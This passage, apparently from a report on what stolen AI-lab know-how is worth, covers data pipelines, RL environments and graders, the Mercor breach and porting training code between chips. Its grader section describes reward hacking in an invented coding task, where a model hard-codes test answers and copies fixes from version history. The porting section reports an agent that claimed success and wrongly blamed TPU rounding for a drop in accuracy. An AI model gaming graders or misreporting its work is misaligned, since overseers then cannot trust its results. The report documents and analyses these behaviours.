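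The pipeline must also remove copies. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and calculates 112 numbers from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If s is the similarity of their sets of sequences, from 0 to 1, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method therefore catches about 5% of page pairs with a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75, and nearly all at 0.9. Adjusting the 14 or the eight changes how similar two pages must be before the method starts to treat them as copies.

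Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates within each of their 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately worked much better than removing them across all 96, which they had expected to work best but which barely helped. When they removed duplicates across all the snapshots, the 10% of the data that survived in one old snapshot was worse than the 90% they had deleted, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. The final code handles one snapshot at a time, which an outsider could easily mistake for a shortcut to save computing.

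Later teams have improved on this step. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports consistently higher scores after also removing repeated passages from FineWeb. The CuraWeb team targeted pages that share a template but differ in details, such as separate salary calculators for every American state. They used an embedding model, which turns each page into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The same similarity score means different things in different embedding models, so a thief who copied the similarity cut-offs would also need the embedding model.

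### Scoring, rewriting and mixing

Rules can remove boilerplate, but *FLUX* (2026) points out that they can't reliably remove fluent text with little content. To filter out that text, developers train a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. Scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens.

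The DataComp-LM classifier is simpler still, and its value lies mostly in the examples it learned from. Models trained on the text it selected scored 35.7 when the examples of good text were Wikipedia pages, and 41.0 when they were a set of instructions and answers plus popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Few people would have guessed that the second set would work better, but someone who knows this can explain it in one sentence.

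There is more than one useful idea of quality, though. Su and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers agreed on only 10% of the pages that either one picked. They combined three classifiers by taking each page's highest score, which gave 20 quality bands. To test each band, they trained a partly finished 8-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens.

Good text is scarce, so some pipelines have a language model rewrite it. Nemotron-CC includes 1.9 trillion tokens of such synthetic text, made with five prompts for things like summaries or questions and answers. Replacing half of the repeated copies of good pages with rewritten versions raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7. When Ettinger and colleagues tested the same material for Olmo 3, they found the questions and answers useful, but the other four sets did worse than natural text. Both findings can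 be right, because the Nemotron-CC test compared rewritten text with pages the model had already seen several times. The rewriting method may therefore be worth stealing only for a thief who is short of good text.

The last decisions are how much of each kind of text to use and when. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, making 480 groups. To set the proportions, it trained about five tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, for every source or topic under test. When new material arrived late, the team froze the existing mix and treated it as a single source so that it didn't have to repeat the earlier trials. The chosen web mix did worse than the natural proportions on only 13 of 54 tasks. The team also found that judging the tiny models on different tests produced different mixes, so the proportions record what a developer wants its model to be good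 at.

Developers usually save some of the best text for a shorter stage called midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 sources of mathematics for this stage in 80 small training runs and used five of them. Reflection fixes the exact order of its pretraining text before training starts. It cuts up long documents and scatters the pieces, because a document that fills several batches in a row can cause sudden jumps in the training measurements.

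### Measured gains

The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The DataComp-LM experiments produced the DCLM dataset. Within each row, the models differ only in their data.

| Older data | Newer data | Model size | Training tokens | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu (2024) | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | 33% | 37% |
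| FineWeb-Edu | DCLM (2024) | 7 billion | 280 billion | 37.3% | 50.8% |
| DCLM | Nemotron-CC, best part (2024) | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 59.0% |
| DCLM | CuraWeb (2026) | 3 billion | 200 billion | 39.2% | 47.2% |

The team that built the newer dataset ran each comparison, and MMLU overstates some of the gains. Across ten benchmarks, CuraWeb beat DCLM by only 1.8 points, though it kept that lead when the team extended training to a trillion tokens. Teams also rank the datasets differently. Su and colleagues found the full Nemotron-CC slightly better than DCLM, while the CuraWeb team found it slightly worse.

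Better data can also substitute for computing power. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on DCLM scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computing power in training. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Reflection has a cleaner way to measure the saving. It trains a series of models of increasing size with its existing data and fits a curve relating computing to loss. When a change lowers the loss, the team reads off how much computing the old data would have needed to do as well:

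compute efficiency = computing the old data would need ÷ computing the new data used

The team treats changes of less than 5% as noise. Its quality classifier achieved 1.35 relative to DCLM's. Repeating the best pages more often gave roughly 10% more than sampling the chosen pages evenly.

Suppose a rival plans a training run as large as Beam's, which used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, or about 4.1 million chip-hours. The rival intends to sort its English web pages with DCLM's public classifier. If it stole Reflection's classifier and got the full gain, it would need

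4.13 million ÷ 1.35 = 3.06 million chip-hours

and would save about 1.1 million, or 26%. At an invented price of $3 per chip-hour, that is $3.2 million.

This estimate is probably too high. The 1.35 is an average over much smaller models, and it concerns predicting general web text. Reflection expected no gain on code or science, which made up 59% of Beam's training tokens. The net saving from theft would also be less than $3.2 million, because the rival could train a better classifier itself. Reflection did so by having a language model label several hundred thousand pages, and scoring all of FineWeb took only 6,000 chip-hours. Theft would mostly spare a competent rival the trials needed to find a good recipe. The rival could also use the classifiers that NVIDIA published in 2024, which Reflection didn't include in its comparison.

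### What each part gives a thief

The parts of a pipeline differ enormously in size. Some sizes in the table are rough estimates.

| What the thief copies | Approximate size | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing proportions | Kilobytes | The result of the mixing trials |
| Code, settings and prompts | Megabytes | Every step and threshold |
| Quality classifiers | Up to about a gigabyte | A way to rank any page, including new ones |
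| Processed data | Tens of terabytes | Text ready for training |
| Raw web crawl | Petabytes | Nothing secret, since Common Crawl is public |

CuraWeb's scoring model has 300 million parameters, or about 600 megabytes at two bytes each. Olmo's deduplicated web text is 36.5 terabytes uncompressed, about 60,000 times as large. A lab has a fair chance of noticing a transfer of that size, but the scoring model would fit on a memory stick.

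The small parts depend on each other. Two classifiers define the topics and quality bands that the Olmo proportions refer to. Without the classifiers, a thief would know how much "Science and Technology" text to use but not exactly which pages belonged in that category. Someone who took the code, the classifiers and the proportions could download a public crawl and rebuild much of the dataset. They could also process newer web pages, whereas stolen text gradually goes out of date.

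Ettinger and colleagues unintentionally tested how well this kind of rebuilding works. Licence terms kept them from using three synthetic datasets, so they made their own versions by following the published methods, but used a different language model to rewrite the mathematics. The table shows how many points each version added on a mathematics or programming test.

| Dataset | Test | Original | Rebuilt |
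|---|---|---|---|
| SwallowMath | MATH | 16.0 | 18.5 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | MATH | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| SwallowCode | HumanEval | 10.3 | 5.0 |

The method alone was enough to recover the gain in mathematics, but at first it recovered only half the gain in programming. The amounts of text weren't always equal, and the rebuilt code dataset reached 13.5 points when the team used more of it.

Processed data is most valuable to a thief who can't rebuild it. Some of Beam's training text came from commercial suppliers, and its midtraining stage used licensed textbooks, neither of which a thief could get from Common Crawl. Material that paid experts write for later training stages isn't available there either. Stealing the finished text would also save the cost of running the pipeline, including the rewriting. A newcomer with chips but few data engineers would probably want the text itself, while a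 rival with its own collection would get more from the classifiers and experiment records.

### How much is already public, and how much carries over

Much of this know-how is public. NVIDIA released the Nemotron-CC data, code and classifiers, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) draws heavily on NVIDIA's published datasets. Its list of proportions is little more than a weight for each subset, such as 2 for one mathematics set and 0.5 for a large synthetic set. Reflection based its repetition schedule on Olmo's.

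By late 2024, open data could already match a leading company's private data for training a model of modest size. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC. It averaged 64.7 on ten tests, against 64.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on the same number of tokens. Results at 32 billion parameters are more mixed. Olmo 3 scores lower than Qwen 2.5, whose training data is private, on programming (39.7 to 48.3) and mathematics (61.9 to 64.7), but higher on questions that need a written answer (79.8 to 68.5). Factors other than data may explain some of these differences. No one outside the leading labs can compare open data with the labs' current private data, and Reflection's classifier suggests that sizeable gains remained to be found after 2024.

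Settings copied from one training run may also fail in another. DataComp-LM got its best results by keeping only the top 10% of pages. In Reflection's smallest test, keeping the top three of 20 quality bands worked best, but in its largest tests, keeping six did. Beam's training run was much longer than any of these, so the team kept nine. A configuration file would contain only that final number, without the experiment logs that show how the best number grows with the size of the run.

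Classifiers have similar limits. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA translated web pages into English and scored them with its existing classifiers, which gave high marks to some advertisements and everyday conversations. NVIDIA, which had built the classifiers, noticed these errors only after it had started training the model, so a thief could miss them too.

Pipeline settings can also work less well in another language. *FineWeb2* (2025) reused FineWeb's deduplication settings for many languages, but in some of them removing duplicates helped little or not at all. A small Turkish project, described in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), copied the same settings but applied its own quality filter to FineWeb2's Turkish text.

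Adding a data source that improves one training dataset can make another worse. In the DataComp-LM tests, Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other respected sources to several web datasets. The score for C4, an older dataset, rose from 23.7 to 25.9, but the score for DCLM fell from 31.1 to 29.9. A rival that already has a good pipeline therefore can't assume that a stolen component will improve it, and would have to run its own ablations to find out.

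## Reinforcement learning environments, graders and evaluation software

Developers also store know-how in their software for reinforcement learning and evaluation. Outside companies make many of the tasks and graders, so copies of them often exist beyond the lab that uses them.

### Building one coding task

In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that sell RL environments. In one common type of task they describe, a model must fix a bug in a software project. The following example is a task of this type with invented details.

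Suppose a hotel's booking program crashed whenever someone booked a room for 29 February, until its programmers fixed the bug. A task builder who wants models to practise fixing it takes the project's files as they stood just before the fix and packs them into a container, a bundle that also holds the operating system and other software the project needs. The model gets tools for running commands and editing files, and a short instruction to stop the crash.

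The builder also writes tests that are hidden from the model. Some fail on the original program and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should continue to pass, which catches fixes that break something else. When the model signals that it has finished, the grader runs all the tests and scores the attempt 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Last comes a difficulty check, in which a model attempts the task many times. GRPO and similar methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if every attempt gets the same score. If each attempt has a chance p of passing, the chance that all n attempts get the same score is

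pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all 64 attempts is 73% when p is 0.5%, 27% when p is 2%, and 14% when p is 3%. This fits what several interviewees told Barber and Denain, which was that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no model ever solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. At the other extreme, a developer might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

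### How a grader accumulates repairs

The first version of a grader rarely works, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the booking example, suppose the tests check only one date and the builder leaves them in the project folder. The model reads them and makes the program return the expected answer for that date. The builder hides the tests and adds more dates, but the project's version history still contains the programmers' own fix, and the model copies it. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention this trick, along with searching the web for a solution. The builder deletes the later history and blocks web access. Now the grader is too strict, because one test requires an error message with exact wording that the instructions don't include.

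| Invented example, 64 attempts per version | Passed | Really fixed the bug | Next repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Visible tests, one date | 52 | 6 | Hide the tests, add dates |
| 2. Hidden tests | 40 | 9 | Delete later history, block the web |
| 3. No history or web | 8 | 15 | Stop testing the message's wording |
| 4. No wording test | 15 | 15 | None yet |

Someone who saw only the first version's 81% pass rate would have discarded the task as too easy, although the model actually fixed the bug less than 10% of the time. Training on the second version would have done harm by teaching the model to look for answers, since 31 of the 40 attempts that version rewarded had copied the answer.

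A thief who copies the fourth version gets the extra dates, the script that deletes the history and the block on web access, without having seen a model cheat. But the copy contains no trace of the deleted wording test, so a thief who writes new tasks could easily repeat that mistake.

Public benchmarks go through the same process. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task in that benchmark, which tests how well agents work at a command line, is a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the new version repaired 28 of the previous version's 89 tasks. Some needed repair because outside software had changed since the task was built. Others had limits on computing resources that were too tight for a correct solution to finish, or instructions that didn't match the tests.

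The maintainers of Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks for version 4.0, and they keep a log of changes for each task. Their version numbers show the kind of repair. A change in the first number means that everyone must run the test again. A change in the second, for instance after a fix for a reward hack, means that saved attempts only need to be regraded. After a change in the third, old scores remain valid. If a private lab keeps similar logs, a thief who took them would get both the repairs and the reasons for them.

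Even after its flaws are fixed, a grader checks only part of what makes work good. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a coding task can pass the tests, but some of them make better design choices than others.

### What labs pay for environments

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. The software in which the tasks run costs extra. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is still small compared with the cost of computing. OpenAI's research computing alone is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

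Training on a task can also cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million:

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions of Mechanize, which sells environments and wants labs to pay more for good ones. Whatever the exact figure, a thief who steals a task still has to pay for the computing.

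These prices reflect what labs expect to gain from environments, which may differ from what they actually gain. Inherent's Faraday provides some direct evidence of the actual gain, since what it learned from a few hundred tasks carried over to fields it hadn't trained on. But that experiment doesn't show how much worse Faraday would have performed with carelessly built graders.

Bad environments are common. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. A lab's collection therefore contains some know-how because the lab has thrown out the bad ones. But the files wouldn't give a thief the organisation that produced them, so the thief would still have to learn how to make new tasks. Environment builders said that finding experts was fairly easy, and that managing them and checking their work was the main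 obstacle to growth.

### Private tests and noisy scores

Developers need tests to find out which of their changes worked. Private tests are particularly useful because a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public. A stolen test can lose its value in the same way. If the thief trains on the questions, the thief's scores no longer measure its models' ability, and the victim can no longer use the test to compare its models with the thief's.

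The know-how in an evaluation includes the harness settings as well as the questions, because the settings affect the score. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources. Agents scored six percentage points higher with the most generous allowance than with the tightest, a bigger gap than usually separates the top models on a leaderboard. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra allowance mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before. A lab could therefore mistake a higher score caused by its server settings for an improvement in its model.

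Scores also vary between runs of the same system on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by agents at a set of programming tasks. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even when they set the models to choose the most probable token each time.

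With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a change that has no effect will look at least two points better about one time in six. Averaging ten runs before the change and ten after cuts that to about one in 700, but it takes 20 runs to test one idea. A lab that has done this for hundreds of ideas has records of which changes worked. A thief with a perfect copy of the harness could use it to judge future changes, but would need a lot of compute to reproduce those records.

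### The Mercor breach

The largest known theft from a company that makes such material was from Mercor in March 2026. Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023, recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training material for AI labs. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to Fortune (2026), the specialists write tasks and scoring rubrics, which list the criteria a grader applies. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds the software in which such tasks run.

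Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information about some of its experts. The intruder got in through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many other companies also used. In an update on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that its investigation was complete and that the effect on customers' information was "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

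The other public information about the stolen data comes mainly from the people selling it. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The gang published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), citing court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Mercor did not state a volume in its notice or its update.

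If the breakdown is right, nearly three quarters of the haul would be no use for training a rival's model on professional tasks. At 40 characters a line, 939 gigabytes of source code would be about 23 billion lines, about 87,000 times the length of Megatron-LM, so most of it must be something other than code that people wrote, such as stored data or repeated copies. But the valuable part could be tiny. If a task and its rubric take up ten kilobytes, 100,000 of them would fit into one gigabyte. The claimed size is therefore almost no guide to how much know-how the thieves took.

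The asking price doesn't establish how useful the stolen data is either. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports an alleged price of $1 million for nonexclusive use, while Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day. He thinks the contractors' work could have cost many times the asking price if the data includes material from a substantial share of Mercor's projects. But he also says that nobody outside knows how much of the data concerns training methods and how much concerns the contractors. A low price could mean that the data is a bargain or that the sellers couldn't show buyers anything very useful. Stolen goods also sell at a discount, and a buyer might not pay the asking price.

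Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, and a spokesman confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026). Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI said in April that it was investigating but had not paused its projects, while Anthropic declined to comment.

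In its June update, Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. This seems to conflict with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. The other big customers seem to have stayed. Fortune puts Mercor's annual revenue rate at $2 billion in June, up from $1 billion the year before, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was discussing a doubled valuation in July. The labs received findings specific to them, so their staying is mild evidence that the damage was small, though they may also have had few other suppliers of the same size.

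A blog post by ajing, based on second-hand accounts, says that the stolen material includes many dated versions of labs' rubrics. Nobody has confirmed this. The post correctly argues that a competitor with one snapshot would miss the lessons behind the revisions, but a competitor with several dated versions could compare them and recover some of those lessons. It is also unknown whether any rival has bought the data or trained a better model with it, so the breach is poor evidence of what such files are worth to a rival, though it is good evidence that a vendor can lose control of them.

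### Copies that a lab doesn't guard

Whatever the thieves took, Mercor held material connected with several competing labs, and none of those labs controlled Mercor's security. Barber and Denain report that labs have been building more environments in-house, partly to avoid vendors' profit margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Labs can also have a vendor's experts work inside the lab's own platform, which Mercor says limited the damage. This may not be enough if the vendor also monitors its workers. Lawsuits against Mercor allege that the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, which could show a customer's platform. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

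How much a thief saves also depends on the lab's contract with its vendor. If the vendor sells the same tasks to anyone, a rival can buy them, and theft saves only the purchase price. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

Suppose a lab buys 5,000 exclusive tasks at an invented price of $4,500 each, for $22.5 million. A rival steals them instead of buying 5,000 similar nonexclusive tasks at $1,000 each. The rival saves at most $5 million and, by Mechanize's estimate, would still spend $12 million on computing to train with them. The lab loses the exclusivity that it paid an extra $17.5 million for. A lab can therefore have good reason to protect its environments even when a thief would gain fairly little.

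### Running stolen environments elsewhere

Environments are much less tied to particular AI chips than training code is, because a container like the one in the booking example runs on an ordinary server, and the model works in it by sending commands and reading the results. A thief would still have to connect the environment to a different training framework. Changes to outside software can also break a task, as happened with Terminal-Bench. If the grader is a language model, the thief needs the same model or has to check that a substitute gives similar scores.

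Environments lose value as models improve. By September 2026 the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex program, scored 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because every current family of models solved them on all five attempts. The software around a task can stay useful longer than the task. A coding environment often supports only one task, but a replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. A thief could also write harder tasks for the replica.

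A leading lab's tasks can still be useful to a thief after the lab has outgrown them, because the thief's models may be weaker. A task that the leader is about to discard, and that its model passes 70% of the time, might be one that a follower's model passes 20% of the time, which would make it close to ideal for training the follower's model. The leader's newest tasks could be less useful to the follower, since a weaker model might never solve them and so would learn nothing.

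A trailing lab may not need to use the environments for reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. It can also collapse because of a mismatch between training and inference. A lab that stole records of a strong model's successful attempts could use them as examples for fine-tuning without getting any of the environments to run.

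## How far training code is tied to particular chips and clusters

The container for an RL task runs on almost any server, but a training framework gets much of its speed from code that engineers wrote for one kind of chip and one network. A thief with other hardware has to rewrite that code or accept slower training. How much this protects the victim depends on how slow training is at first and how long the rewriting takes.

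### One attention kernel on successive chips

In the attention step, a language model calculates how much each token should draw on the others. The kernel multiplies two matrices to get a score for each pair of tokens. It then converts each row of scores into proportions, which takes one exponential per score, and multiplies these by a third matrix. A text of 32,768 tokens has over a billion pairs. A chip has one large, slow memory, and each of its cores has a small, fast one. If a program keeps writing scores to the slow memory and reading them back, the chip spends time waiting for data.

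FlashAttention, a public kernel from 2022, processes attention scores one small tile at a time in fast memory and keeps running totals so the result is still exact. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), this made attention two to three times as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, the public library most researchers use to build models. But the best tile size depends on the amount of fast memory, which varies between generations of chips. Version 2 divided the work better among the cores. The developers wrote version 3 for Nvidia's H100, which can move data and calculate at the same time and supports FP8, an 8-bit number format that older Nvidia chips lack. Modular, an AI software company, gives version 3's top speed as 740 trillion operations a second, or 75% of the chip's peak.

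This design did not suit Nvidia's next chip, the B200. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, explains why with figures for a single core. The last two rows of the table apply those figures to one tile of 128 by 128 scores.

| For one core | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations per clock cycle | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials per clock cycle | 16 | 16 |
| Cycles of matrix work per tile | 2,048 | 1,024 |
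| Cycles of exponentials per tile | 1,024 | 1,024 |

On the H100, a core can finish the exponentials while the matrix work is still running. On the B200, the two take equally long, so the exponentials become a bottleneck. Version 4 therefore calculates some of them as polynomials, on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, and skips small corrections to the running totals. It also uses 256 kilobytes of memory per core that the H100 doesn't have. It reaches 1,613 trillion operations a second, 71% of the B200's peak, and runs up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a more general language.

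Zadouri and colleagues warn that moving an older kernel to the B200 either wastes much of the chip's speed or is impossible, because the B200 doesn't support the H100's matrix instructions. Their own design may soon be outdated, since the B300 computes exponentials twice as fast. *MpFA* (2026) points out that even the consumer card of the B200's generation needs different attention kernels.

A kernel can therefore lose much of its value even when its owner buys the same company's next chip. But all four versions of FlashAttention are free. The developers' blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*, reports that Nvidia has built many of the techniques into its own library, which is now about as fast. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) have since published a version that is 7.3% faster on average. Someone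 who stole a lab's private kernel for ordinary attention would gain only whatever speed advantage it had over these versions. Kernels for an unpublished model design would be worth more, because no free version exists.

### The arithmetic of a bad port

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful calculation. The computing time for a training run is

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

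Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ operations and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. If a thief moves the framework to chips with the same peak but reaches only 15% utilisation, the run takes 18.5 million chip-hours, or 77 days. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the lower utilisation costs an extra $35 million or so.

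That sum would pay for many kernel engineers, so a thief planning several large runs should fix the port first. For a single model, a thief might instead accept the 48 extra days of training, which would be quicker if the fix took six months.

### Ports to Huawei, AMD and Google chips

Most developers write their low-level AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it hard to switch to other companies' chips. Switching is much easier for inference (running a finished model) than for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had the smaller one, V4-Flash, running on more than eight chip architectures the same day. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes custom kernels that run the model on four AMD MI250 accelerators,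 producing 89 tokens a second for one user and a total of 1,327 for 64 simultaneous users.

Training also requires a backward pass through the model to calculate each update. In FlashAttention-4, this pass needs five matrix multiplications per tile, compared with two in the forward pass. The chips must also store the optimiser's records and exchange results at every step.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the most detailed figures for a training port. The team continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Utilisation was 11.67% with the public recipe the team started from. At that rate, the example above would take 23.8 million chip-hours.

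In the team's measurements, communication between chips took 52% of the time. The slowest kernel, which handles the backward pass of DeepSeek's unusual attention design, took 17% of the calculation time, but the chips' arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that. Most of the rest was spent moving data. The model also launched huge numbers of tiny kernels, which wrote results to slow memory only for the next kernel to read them back.

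The team divided the model differently among the chips, moved the optimiser's records to ordinary memory and fetched them in pieces, and merged or rewrote kernels. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, which would cut the example to 8.1 million chip-hours. The report appeared about three months after DeepSeek released the model, so a competent team needed only months to remove most of the penalty. But this team had help that a thief might lack. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that Huawei led the project, which used a cluster of 1,000 chips. The team also worked only on later training stages, which adapt a finished model.

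The best evidence on Google's chips, called TPUs, concerns small programs. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) used Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, to move ten research projects from Nvidia chips to TPUs. Eight of the ports preserved the original results. The median port cost $9.74 in model fees and took under two hours, and people had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. Of 70 attempts to run the code, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In half of those 26, the program ran very slowly or used more and more memory, often because the software kept recompiling it.

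One silent failure changed the training itself. A port that matched the original on one TPU (86.54% accuracy against 86.53%) fell to 84.89% on four. The program limited the size of each update by "clipping" any gradient larger than 1. The original averaged the gradients from all the examples and then clipped the result, whereas the port clipped each chip's gradient first. Suppose one chip has a gradient of 4 and the other three have 0. Averaging first gives 1, which needs no clipping. Clipping first gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, so the model learns a quarter as much from that step. The agent reported success, and when asked about the lower score it blamed the TPU's rounding. (Rounding can indeed ruin reinforcement learning after a port, but the single-chip run had used the same arithmetic.)

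Sun and colleagues could spot the fault because they had results from the original program on an Nvidia chip, which a thief might lack.

The software for porting code is also improving. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch programs on TPUs more directly than its predecessor. In one test, it ran the original files unchanged. The TPU was busy 88% of the time, up from 11% with the older software, and finished training 1.86 times as fast as a modest Nvidia chip. Free tools like this make it easier to adapt both stolen code and a rival's own code.

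### DeepSeek's move towards Huawei

DeepSeek's work with Huawei is the closest a leading lab has come to changing chips, though the extent of the change is easy to overstate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, states that the company tested one important kernel, which overlaps communication with calculation, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The kernel made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and the company released the Nvidia version. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei claimed its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, while DeepSeek did not say which chips it had used.

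Press reports on which chips DeepSeek used for training vary in reliability. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* states flatly that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*, an American official told Reuters that a DeepSeek model may have been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200's generation. TechCentral.ie notes that Nvidia called reports that smugglers had supplied such chips "farfetched". If DeepSeek did train V4 mostly on Nvidia hardware, then by early 2026 the company that knew the code best still hadn't moved training, the hardest part of the work, to other chips.

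Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek spent months with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer rewriting parts of the model's code. So even with the chipmakers' help, DeepSeek apparently took months to adapt its own code, mostly for inference.

DeepSeek plans to pretrain its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources quoted in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training is reportedly planned for 2027 on the Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's earlier *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre large enough for such a run. DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess,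 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). A company has less porting to do if it can get chips made to suit its software, but few thieves could have chips made to suit a stolen codebase.

### What others could reuse from DeepSeek's code

In February 2025, DeepSeek published several parts of its infrastructure within a week. This gave outsiders roughly what a thief would get from a partial copy of a lab's low-level code. The parts differ widely in how much they depend on the hardware.

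| Part | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Calculates DeepSeek's form of attention | Nvidia H100-class chips |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices in FP8 | Nvidia H100-class chips |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to the right sub-networks | Nvidia chips and fast network links |
| 3FS | Stores and supplies training data | Fast disks and a fast network |
| DualPipe | Schedules work so that chips wait less | Enough memory and slow enough communication |
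| EPLB | Spreads busy sub-networks across chips | Almost nothing |

Someone with similar Nvidia chips could use the first three almost unchanged, but on other chips they would serve mainly as worked examples. EPLB is a short planning program that could go into nearly any framework for mixture-of-experts models.

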